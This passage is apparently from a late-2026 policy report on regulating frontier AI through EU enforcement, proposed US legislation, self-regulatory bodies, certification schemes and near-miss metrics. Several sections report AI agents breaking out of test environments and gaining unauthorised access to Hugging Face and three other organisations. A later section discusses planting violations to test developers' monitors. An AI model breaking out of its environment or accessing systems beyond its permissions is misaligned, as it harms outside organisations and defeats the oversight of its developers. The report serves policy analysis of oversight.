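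The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, or have it withdrawn or recalled. However, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers when these aren't enough. This approach resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid and has the same weakness where the possible harm is catastrophic.

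The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. It asked how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to respond. Virkkunen later said the safety questions went to about ten companies, some of them Chinese, and came with guidance on how to conduct outside evaluations (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). All the companies replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

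During tests, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more specific questions. These covered every instance in which a model had broken out of its test environment, any effects on the EU and any changes the company had made afterwards, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that the Commission appointed in June, helped write the questions. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned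 of some cases from the press. She thought the developers sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

Constantin reports that lawyers question whether the Act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased research model. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but OpenAI meant its test to stay isolated, so it isn't clear that this exception applies. The Commission would have a stronger argument for applying the Act to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that also took part.

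If the lawyers are right, the EU's rules have a serious gap, because a model can cause harm before anyone sells it, as Hugging Face found. Under the code, signatories should reduce risks throughout a model's life, but the code is voluntary, and the Commission can't use it to extend the Act to conduct the Act exempts.

All the enforcement steps announced so far have been requests for information. Virkkunen said in November that formal investigations were also possible. The AI Office may struggle to conduct several at once, since only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in June, according to Pisonero Hernández. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

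The AI Office can get some help from outside evaluators if it can trust them. It is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and their financial and managerial independence from the developer, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. That would be a step towards accreditation, which Illinois lacks, although the office's report on the plan says its views may still change. The office will hold a workshop on embedded evaluators in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks how much these evaluators should be allowed to publish and whether a regulator should grade them.

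### What happens when standards are late

The Commission's original 2023 request to Europe's standards bodies covered high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software, but not general-purpose models. The bodies missed their first deadline, in April 2025. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems and, according to Lawfare, tied the delay to the readiness of the standards. The final amendments moved most of these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028 (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)).

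Postponing the rules spared companies from guessing how to comply. For example, a firm that sells hiring software must make it suitably accurate, but without a standard neither the firm nor an inspector can be sure how to measure accuracy. But the delay also makes job applicants wait longer for protection, and it sets an awkward precedent. Companies supply many of the experts on standards committees, and they have less reason to hurry if late standards postpone the law.

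The amendments left the duties for general-purpose models in force. Developers could use the code, so the Commission didn't have to wait for a standard before it began enforcement. The delay still causes problems, mainly for companies that reject the code and the officials who must assess their alternatives, because neither group has an agreed technical benchmark.

But an early standard could have been worse. It might have adopted quick tests of biological knowledge as the accepted measure of biological risk, and Anthropic's models now pass most of those tests. A developer could still cite the standard in its defence, and the Commission would have to prove that the tests were no longer good enough.

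## Proposals for joining rules, standards and audits in the United States

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act. It has a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and several proposals for stronger measures. The proposals combine rules, standards and audits in different ways and give developers different reasons to comply.

| Design | Who sets the goal | Who writes the detail | Who checks | Why a developer would comply |
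|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The White House and the signatories | The signatories | An auditor hired by each company | Reputation and political pressure |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress | Congress | The Commerce Department sets minimum requirements, and developers write their frameworks | Auditors, plus licensed verifiers at the biggest developers | Daily fines and emergency orders |
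| Supervised self-regulation | Congress and a federal agency | An industry body, subject to the agency's approval | The industry body or outside auditors | Compulsory membership, fines and suspensions |
| Regulatory markets | The government | Competing private regulators | The private regulators, under government licence | A legal duty to hire one of them |
| Certification for legal protection | Private bodies, with government authorisation | The same private bodies | The same private bodies | Protection from some lawsuits |

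### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the one-page Accord on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes four layers of control. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and to stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator each check that these controls work. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the other three layers.

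None of this is legally binding. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the Accord names no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies are to develop standards at regular meetings among themselves. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assurance, so she has an interest in the answer. But the question is fair, because the Accord has nothing like the board that inspects American accounting firms.

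In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due around the start of February 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, officials met the companies on 3 December, and the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January. The auditor could therefore be hired a month before there are any agreed minimum standards to audit against. The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

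Deadlines make the Accord easier to judge because outsiders will be able to see whether a company has appointed an auditor, though they won't necessarily learn what the auditor found.

### A federal law with licensed verifiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would put outside assessment under a federal agency. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. They took it from a broader draft called the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Anthropic has circulated its own federal bill, which would likewise override significant parts of state law.

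The FRONTIER Act uses California's computing threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but sorts companies by spending as well as revenue. A developer counts as large if, over the past three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It counts as very large if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. A start-up that earned $100 million and spent $3 billion over three years would be large under the bill but not under California's law, where the revenue test is $500 million in one year. A start-up with the same spending but no revenue would not be subject to the main duties of either.

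A large developer would have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check its compliance, much as in Illinois. But a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. This addresses a weakness of the state laws, which let developers decide how much to promise.

A very large developer would also need a verifier licensed by the Under Secretary to judge whether its safeguards are good enough, including for models it uses only internally. The bill defines safeguards as good enough when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

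That goal is sensible but hard to audit. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $10 billion but might contribute to an attack that does $500 billion of damage. If the chance of such an attack is 1%, the expected damage is $5 billion and the model passes; at 3%, it is $15 billion and the model fails. No existing test can reliably distinguish those probabilities, so competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" even to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure.

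The rules for verifiers resemble parts of Gujarat's reform. A verifier must report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften it first. The Under Secretary can order another assessment to reproduce the findings. A verifier loses its licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to act on its advice.

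The developer would still choose its verifier. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless the victim proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But under this protection, a careless verifier mainly risks losing its licence and reputation.

### Incidents, fines and the power to stop a model

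Under the bill, developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell law enforcement if somebody's life is in imminent danger. Unlike California's law, the bill counts unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control of a model as critical safety incidents even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would have found it harder to argue that the attack on Hugging Face fell outside this definition.

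Fines can reach $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that reported an incident 30 days late could therefore owe up to $30 million, whereas Illinois caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million.

Developers could release models without prior approval, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that finds such a risk would have 72 hours to notify the Secretary, who could then issue a provisional order. The order would take effect immediately and could cover internal use as well as sales. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days unless a final order had replaced it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making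 a new finding.

Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully breaks one could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill also makes these orders the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would give developers some protection from improvised White House interventions.

The bill is weaker in less urgent cases. If a verifier finds a serious gap that isn't about to cause a disaster, the developer must describe what it intends to do, and the verifier must give an opinion on the plan. But the bill doesn't clearly require the developer to close the gap, although later regulations might. Judged by Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, the bill offers too little between persuasion and a shutdown. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that sponsored California's SB 813, supports the bill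 but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early. The Foundation for American Innovation, which also supports it, sees the government's limited role as an advantage. That role would suit officials who lack the expertise to second-guess verifiers, but they would have to wait for an emergency before acting.

### Overriding state law

In exchange for these duties, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) identifies the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets, although the word "new" could suggest that existing state laws would survive. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. Their attorneys general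 could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue under the federal act.

The earlier draft would have blocked state laws for only three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), but the bill as introduced has no time limit. At a debate in December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected even to the shorter period, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

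Matt Schruers, who leads the technology trade group CCIA, argued at the same event that companies need one national standard. His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence about the three that apply only to frontier developers, which are already similar.

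Trahan is now rewriting the bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), her summary of 19 November replaces the ban with "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people better than the federal one would remain in force. The new version would probably let Illinois demand an audit every three months, which the original text would have prevented.

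Deciding which law is more protective won't always be easy. Suppose a state requires reports within 24 hours, but only for incidents that injure somebody. Its deadline is stricter than the federal one, but its definition covers fewer incidents, so a court might have to decide whether the state law still applies. Congress could avoid some of these disputes by comparing state and federal duties one at a time.

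### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act hasn't become law. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September. It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January.

Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to her changes. Her version would also require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, where AI does most of the work of building its own successors. As of 29 November, she had not released the full text.

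Any bill will also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects this requirement to favour light regulation. With full attendance, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Those votes will be harder to find without Obernolte's support.

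### A self-regulatory body under federal supervision

*AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes borrowing the model of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Firms must join FINRA to trade securities for the public, and more than 3,000 belong to it. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine, suspend or expel them. Industry fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget.

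The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. Most of FINRA's directors must come from outside the industry. A major change to its rules needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect immediately, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

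Thomas proposes that Congress create a similar body for AI and a new agency to supervise it. The body could grow out of the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary association that included every major frontier developer except xAI when he wrote. Each member would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors, and developers would lend safety researchers to the committees that write the rules.

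For example, the body might require a developer to run further tests before releasing any model that scores above a set threshold on a biological weapons test. If the developer released the model without those tests, the body could suspend the model and fine the developer. The body could adopt a better test as soon as one appeared, and the agency could reverse the change later.

Thomas mainly argues that his proposal would solve the collective action problem that Anthropic cited when it dropped its pledge to pause. Antitrust law makes it risky for rivals to agree on a common delay, but a statute could protect their cooperation, and compulsory membership would hold every company to the same rules. The nuclear industry's INPO inspects its members too, but no federal agency approves its rules. Thomas's argument is persuasive for companies within reach of American law, but it doesn't address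 foreign competitors that release their model weights for anyone to download.

Self-regulation in finance has also had serious failures. In the 1990s, economists found that dealers on the Nasdaq market avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. The SEC responded by requiring more outsiders on the boards of self-regulatory bodies. Thomas thinks a dozen AI developers would be easier to watch than thousands of brokers. But a dozen powerful companies could coordinate more easily, and he accepts that their self-regulatory body would need strong independent directors and protections for whistleblowers. If 12 member companies each had a board seat, independent directors would need 13 seats for a majority.

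The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubts that such a body would stay private or fast. In the 1930s the head of the SEC wanted the stock exchanges to lead while the government kept a "shotgun" behind the door. In 1975, after self-regulation had left gaps, Congress gave the SEC much more control over the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions. Cato expects an AI body to follow the same path until it is effectively a government agency.

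Under the US Constitution, Congress can't give coercive power to a private body unless public officials stay in charge. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found in a preliminary ruling that FINRA, a private body that regulates brokers, probably couldn't expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC reviewed the case. Blocking an AI model could harm a company just as much. A private AI regulator might therefore need substantial government supervision to be constitutional, and that supervision might make it slow.

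This objection weakens Thomas's proposal less than it first seems to, because he already gives the agency the final say over rules and penalties, and routine updates to tests could still take effect quickly. The objection is stronger for urgent decisions. If the agency had to review a suspension before it took effect, customers could keep using a dangerous model during the review. Congress could leave emergency orders to a public official, as the FRONTIER Act does, and let the industry body write the technical standards.

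Cato prefers several specialised private bodies, each under an existing agency. A body for cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. The government's AI testing centre would decide which models are covered and set a minimum standard for evaluations. Only public authorities could impose penalties, or at least they would have to review each penalty promptly before it took effect.

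This would use expertise that agencies already have. But a single frontier model can pose all of these risks at once, so its developer might have to satisfy several bodies. No existing agency is responsible for loss of control, which Cato acknowledges as a real risk. Cato also admits that companies might look for the body with the weakest standards.

### Competing private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose "regulatory markets", a system centred on competition between private regulators. The government sets the required outcome, such as a maximum acceptable level of risk, then licenses private regulators and requires every developer to hire one. The regulators choose their own methods and compete for clients, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fails to deliver the outcome.

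Private regulation is attractive because a private regulator, unlike a government agency, has a commercial reason to invent cheaper and better tests. Such a regulator can also pay enough to hire specialists.

But developers may prefer the laxest regulator to the most efficient one. Suppose a strict regulator takes three months to clear a model and a lax one takes one month. If each month of delay costs the developer $100 million, choosing the lax regulator saves it $200 million, which would be far more than any difference in fees.

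The government is supposed to prevent this by watching outcomes, but catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose each client of the strict regulator has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and each client of the lax one has a 1% chance. If the lax regulator has five clients, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe in ten years is about 60% (0.99<sup>50</sup>). Its record would look as good as its rival's, even though its clients were ten times as likely to cause one.

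So the government would have to test the regulators' work before anything went wrong. Thomas objects that this duplicates effort, and prefers checking whether companies follow set procedures. Procedures are easier to verify, but following them doesn't guarantee that a model is safe. The government also wouldn't have to repeat every test. In Gujarat, rechecking a fifth of pollution readings helped make auditors more honest, although AI evaluations are much harder to repeat.

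The FRONTIER Act partly adopts this idea. Fathom says the bill would create a competitive market of verifiers, since each would propose its own methods and the Under Secretary would decide whether those methods are good enough. The bill's protection against lax verifiers depends on whether Commerce has enough staff to reject weak methods and spot bad work. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether there are enough verifiers and whether they are independent of the industry.

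### Certificates that protect against lawsuits

In 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a voluntary scheme in which private bodies authorised by government would certify developers that meet their standards. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. The first version of California's SB 813 proposed a similar arrangement.

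The effect on safety depends on how demanding the certificate is. Suppose there is a 5% chance that customers will use a model to do $1 billion of damage, and that a $20 million safeguard would cut the chance to 1%. If the developer has to pay for the damage, the safeguard reduces its expected bill from $50 million to $10 million. The safeguard saves $40 million and costs $20 million, so the developer buys it.

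If a certificate removes the liability, the safeguard no longer saves the developer any money, so the developer will buy only what the certifier requires. A lenient certifier might accept a $5 million measure that reduces the risk to 4%.

| Situation | Developer's safety spending | Expected damage to others | Developer's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liable, buys the full safeguard | $20 million | $10 million | $30 million |
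| Certified, full safeguard required | $20 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| Certified, weak measure accepted | $5 million | $40 million | $5 million |

With a strict certificate, the public is as safe as it was under liability, but victims can no longer recover their losses from the developer. A lenient certificate quadruples the expected damage and saves the developer $25 million, so developers have a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier.

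Supporters of the idea can reply that liability works badly for catastrophes anyway, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose the developer in the example could pay only $300 million before going bankrupt. The $20 million safeguard would then reduce its expected bill by only $12 million, from $15 million to $3 million, so the developer wouldn't adopt it. A certifier that required the safeguard would make the public safer than the threat of a lawsuit does. But the developer would have less reason to join, because the legal protection would save it at most $15 million. Avoiding the legal fees and uncertainty of a lawsuit might or might not make up the difference.

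Ball's proposal also discourages lenient certification. According to Thomas, if one member's safety failure leads the government to withdraw a certifier's authorisation, all of that certifier's members lose their protection. Careful companies therefore have a reason to avoid certifiers that admit careless ones. This works only if members have enough at stake in one another's conduct, and Thomas points out that the proposal also allows specialised certifiers with few members. He would require a minimum number of members, which would make each certifier much more like FINRA. Even then, the government would often learn that a certifier was too lenient only after a serious failure.

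## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI

The American proposals combine elements of schemes used in stockbroking, accounting and other older industries. This makes sense only if frontier AI shares the features that made those schemes work. In *Certification Systems for Machine Learning*, Matus and Veale (2022) compared machine learning with goods such as timber and concluded that people planning to certify machine learning were following the wrong precedent.

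Most plans at the time centred on the bodies that write networking standards. Those standards are largely self-enforcing, because a laptop that doesn't follow the wireless standard can't connect to a wireless network. A company that collects its training data badly faces no such penalty, since its model may work just as well for the customer. Matus and Veale therefore look to sustainability schemes, where companies had to be made to comply in other ways.

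They claim two main similarities between the fields. Both involve "credence properties", which buyers can't check even after using the product. A buyer can't tell from a table whether its maker's supplier cleared natural forest, or from a chatbot's answers how much carbon its training emitted. Both fields also have long, fragmented supply chains, in which wealthy firms at the centre depend on workers and suppliers elsewhere. *AI Certification* (2021) adds "Potemkin" attributes, which even an expert can't find in the finished product because they concern how it was made. To check these, an auditor has to visit the forest or read the developer's records.

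The main design lesson is to copy the institutions of sustainability certification as well as its practice of writing standards. The lesson about supply chains carries over well. A sawmill's certificate is worth little if nobody checked the forest, and Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model.

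Matus and Veale were writing about machine learning in general, and most of their examples involve facts that the producer knows or could find out but the buyer doesn't know. A logging company knows where it cut, but a frontier developer may not know what its model can do, because its tests can miss an ability. An auditor can pass on what a company already knows, but has to do new research to find abilities that the developer missed. An undeserved certificate could also do more harm in frontier AI. Deforestation adds up over thousands of sites, so one undeserved certificate there does limited damage, whereas a single frontier model could cause a catastrophe.

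### What certifiers in other sectors told the UK government

In early 2023 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government unit, asked experts in fields including aerospace, nuclear safety, medical devices, cybersecurity and sustainability what makes certification work. CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) reports that certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature, and that principles, standards and methods of checking had to come first.

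The experts also said that some firms seek certification because of their values or brand. According to CDEI, moderately interested firms need a commercial reason, and the least interested may need a legal duty. This is consistent with the Mexican forests, where early certificates went to owners who already managed their land well. The experts also warned that more detailed certificates go out of date sooner. These are opinions rather than measurements, but they come from practitioners who had watched schemes fail.

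Two years later the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considered certifying the processes that AI auditors use and accrediting audit firms, but concluded that the market wasn't mature enough for either. Best practice was still emerging, so a certificate might imply a consensus that didn't exist and make it harder for auditors to change their methods. The government chose to start with the auditors themselves, through a code of ethics and a list of the skills they need. UKAS, the national accreditation body, has since been developing accreditation for firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The standard covers a company's management system, so certification could have the same weakness as Responsible Care's audits.

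### Seven conditions

The older schemes suggest seven conditions that affect whether rules, standards and audits reduce harm. Frontier AI meets none of them fully.

| Condition | A sector where it mattered | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable harm | Pollution: Gujarat's auditors sampled the pollution itself | Mostly not |
| Buyers who reward compliance | Forestry: American retailers put pressure on Chilean timber companies | For some risks |
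| A settled standard | Fisheries: scientists disagreed about which certified stocks were overfished | No |
| Enough firms to compare | Chemicals: researchers could compare thousands of plants | No |
| Independent auditors | Pollution: auditors became more honest when plants stopped choosing and paying them | Partly |
| A state able to act | Fisheries: fleets lost their mackerel certificates, but governments still didn't share out the catch | Partly in the EU, less in the United States |
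| Time to correct mistakes | Fisheries: New Zealand's hoki stocks recovered from a low level | Only for some mistakes |

Some dangers are easier to measure than others. Testers can let a model attack a copy of a real computer system and see whether it gets in. But they can't release a pathogen to check a model's advice on biological weapons, so they have to rely on quizzes, laboratory trials and expert judgement.

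Pressure from buyers may lead AI companies to seek certification. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) notes that business customers began to demand independent security checks from their suppliers, and that the practice spread through supply chains without a regulator enforcing it. The paper predicts that AI certification will spread the same way once customers can compare how trustworthy different systems are. techUK, a trade association, says investors, insurers and purchasing departments have already begun asking for evidence.

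A security check protects the customer's own data, so a bank that buys a chatbot has good reason to pay for one. The bank gains very little from a check that strangers can't use the same model to make a weapon. Buyers will probably reward reliability and privacy much more than protection against catastrophe. Governments are an exception because they also answer for public safety, and Brundage and colleagues want them to require audits when they buy AI.

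*Closing the AI Trust Gap* also proposes copying a green-building scheme that awards certificates at four levels and gives partial credit for energy, water and other features. A system that did well on safety and transparency could earn the lowest level before it had a long track record. That would bring companies in early, but partial credit is risky if one failure can be disastrous, because good documentation doesn't make up for a weak defence against theft. The fisheries standard deals with this by requiring a minimum score on every indicator as well as a minimum average, and an AI scheme could do the same.

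Some auditing can go ahead without a settled standard. Auditors could agree fairly soon on how to choose samples, what access they need and how to report disagreements with the company. The tests will probably keep changing for years, so a standard that fixed them now might last only until the next generation of models.

Auditors have become more independent in one respect, since METR does its embedded work without payment from developers. But developers still decide whom to invite, and the Illinois law lets them choose and pay their auditor. CDEI says schemes also need a way to remove certifiers that perform badly. California has one for its registered auditors, although it relies mainly on complaints.

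Public authorities are catching up unevenly. The European Commission can fine a developer or have a model withdrawn but has few specialists. In the United States, the emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act are still only proposed.

The time for correcting a failure is the condition that varies most. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can repair a filter or switch the model off within hours, far faster than a fish stock can be rebuilt. But it may be too late for any correction if somebody has already copied the weights or used the model in an attack.

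### Fifty developer-years without a catastrophe

Suppose five developers operate under a new law for ten years and none causes a catastrophe. That is 50 developer-years of evidence, and politicians would be tempted to call the law a success.

Assume that each developer has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that the developers are independent of one another. The chance of 50 clean developer-years is then (1 − *p*)<sup>50</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

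(1 − *p*)<sup>50</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/50</sup> ≈ 5.8%

Dividing 3 by the number of observations is quicker and gives 6%. This shortcut works for more than about 30 observations. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications.

With five developers each at the upper bound of 5.8% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 26%. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore can't rule out an annual industry-wide risk that high at the usual level of confidence. Lowering the bound to 0.1% per developer would take about 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 600 years with five developers.

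The assumptions also make the record look more reassuring than it is. Developers copy one another's methods, so a flaw in one company's models may exist in all of them. If the five always had the same outcome, ten years would provide only ten observations, and the bound on the yearly risk would be 26%. The risk also isn't constant, because models keep getting more capable. If only the last two years involved models as powerful as the current ones, there would be only ten relevant observations, and the bound for each developer would again be 26%.

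The 6% bound is the highest risk that fits the record reasonably well, and the true figure could be far lower. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such bounds out of caution can lead to worse decisions. For example, a new developer with five clean years would have an upper bound of 45%. A regulator who treated the bounds as estimates would think this developer nearly eight times as dangerous as the others, even if it trained much weaker models. Winkler and colleagues write that "It is better to be candid than conservative" and recommend combining the record with everything else that is known.

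A decade without a catastrophe is also weak evidence that the law helped. Suppose each developer's yearly risk of causing one is 2% without the law and 1% with it. The chance of fifty developer-years with no catastrophe would then be 36% without the law and 61% with it. Halving the risk would be an enormous achievement, but a catastrophe-free record would be only 1.7 times as likely under that law as under one that had no effect.

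### What to count instead

Evaluators need to count events that happen more often than disasters, such as near misses. Brundage and colleagues take from aviation the lesson that near misses often give early warning of disasters. For frontier AI, they could include models breaking out of test environments, outsiders getting past safety filters and thieves gaining access to weights.

Suppose the industry had 40 serious breakouts in the year before a rule and 20 in the year after. If the true rate hadn't changed, chance would produce a difference that large less than 2% of the time. So one year could provide better evidence about breakouts than a decade would about catastrophes. This again assumes that the events are independent, so evaluators should count the attack on Hugging Face as one incident rather than counting each of the 700 misbehaving agents.

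Near-miss counts are easy to misread, because a company will find more breakouts if it installs better monitoring and may report fewer if it fears fines. CDEI warns that a badly chosen measure can reward the wrong behaviour. If legislators punished companies for a high count alone, companies would have a reason to stop looking for near misses.

One remedy is to plant violations, as the drug company's quality manager did in Ayres and Braithwaite's example. An outside evaluator could have a model take 100 harmless but forbidden actions at random times and record how many the developer's monitors catch. The evaluator knows how many violations it planted, so the developer can't improve its score by reporting fewer. But the monitors may still miss kinds of behaviour that nobody thought to plant.

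A regulator could also choose some of a developer's safety tests at random, have a second team repeat them and compare the results, as Gujarat did with pollution readings. The comparison would measure how honest and competent the testing was, but not how much risk remained. The small number of companies would be less of a problem, because one developer may run hundreds of tests.

All of these measures are useful only if they correlate with the risk of catastrophe, and nobody can confirm that they do without catastrophes to compare them with. American nuclear plants were running more reliably than ever while acid corroded the reactor lid at Davis-Besse. Using several measures reduces the danger of missing a problem like that, and makes it harder for a company to improve one number at the expense of the rest.

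### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue that private standards are the most promising way to govern AI, without claiming that they are ideal. They object that people compare standards with a perfect regulator instead of with existing legislatures and agencies.

On this account, agencies are slow for two reasons. They have to consult the public, analyse a rule's effects and clear it with other agencies, which can take years. They also learn about new technology late, because they aren't in the laboratories where companies develop it. European officials spent over a year on a draft AI Act that assumed each system had one use. ChatGPT then gained 100 million users in two months, and lawmakers had to overhaul the draft.

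Their other example is the use of computing power to decide which models a law covers. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A few months later the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched advanced Western models with much less computing power. Analysts dispute how cheap R1 was, and the EU can add smaller models to its list, but the example shows how quickly a fixed threshold can become outdated.

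Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that large companies can pay specialists to attend every meeting, which charities often can't afford. They also acknowledge that in a standards body where civil society groups make up 15% of participants, the other 85% could declare a consensus over their objections. They suggest requiring agreement within each group, which resembles the Forest Stewardship Council's three chambers.

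Mueller and Yoo also warn against setting standards too early. In the 1980s many governments backed a set of network standards that an international body had planned in advance. Engineers found the design too complicated, and it lost to the internet's protocols, whose designers approved a standard only after seeing it work. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge the objection that waiting for proof may expose the public to avoidable danger.

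Matus and Veale's argument is a more serious difficulty for Mueller and Yoo, because much of their evidence comes from the internet, where a company has to follow the standard to connect. They accept that AI systems depend much less on uniformity. Without that pressure to conform, the least careful developers may ignore even a good standard.

Mueller and Yoo's claim about speed is also doubtful. The European standards bodies missed their first deadline for the AI Act. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which suggests that developers can be surprised by their own advances, a possibility Mueller and Yoo find hard to imagine. Developers learn what their models can do before officials do, but sometimes too late to prevent harm.

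### The case for public testing and approval

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines who carries out audits in nine high-risk settings, including aircraft, medical software and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where failures could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive, checking was expensive or a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, public officials help design the checks, collect evidence and judge it, while for radio devices they supervise the private auditors who do the checking.

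Frontier AI has all of these features, so Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take part directly in the most critical model tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors, under public supervision, could check management and security and run tests that need only ordinary access.

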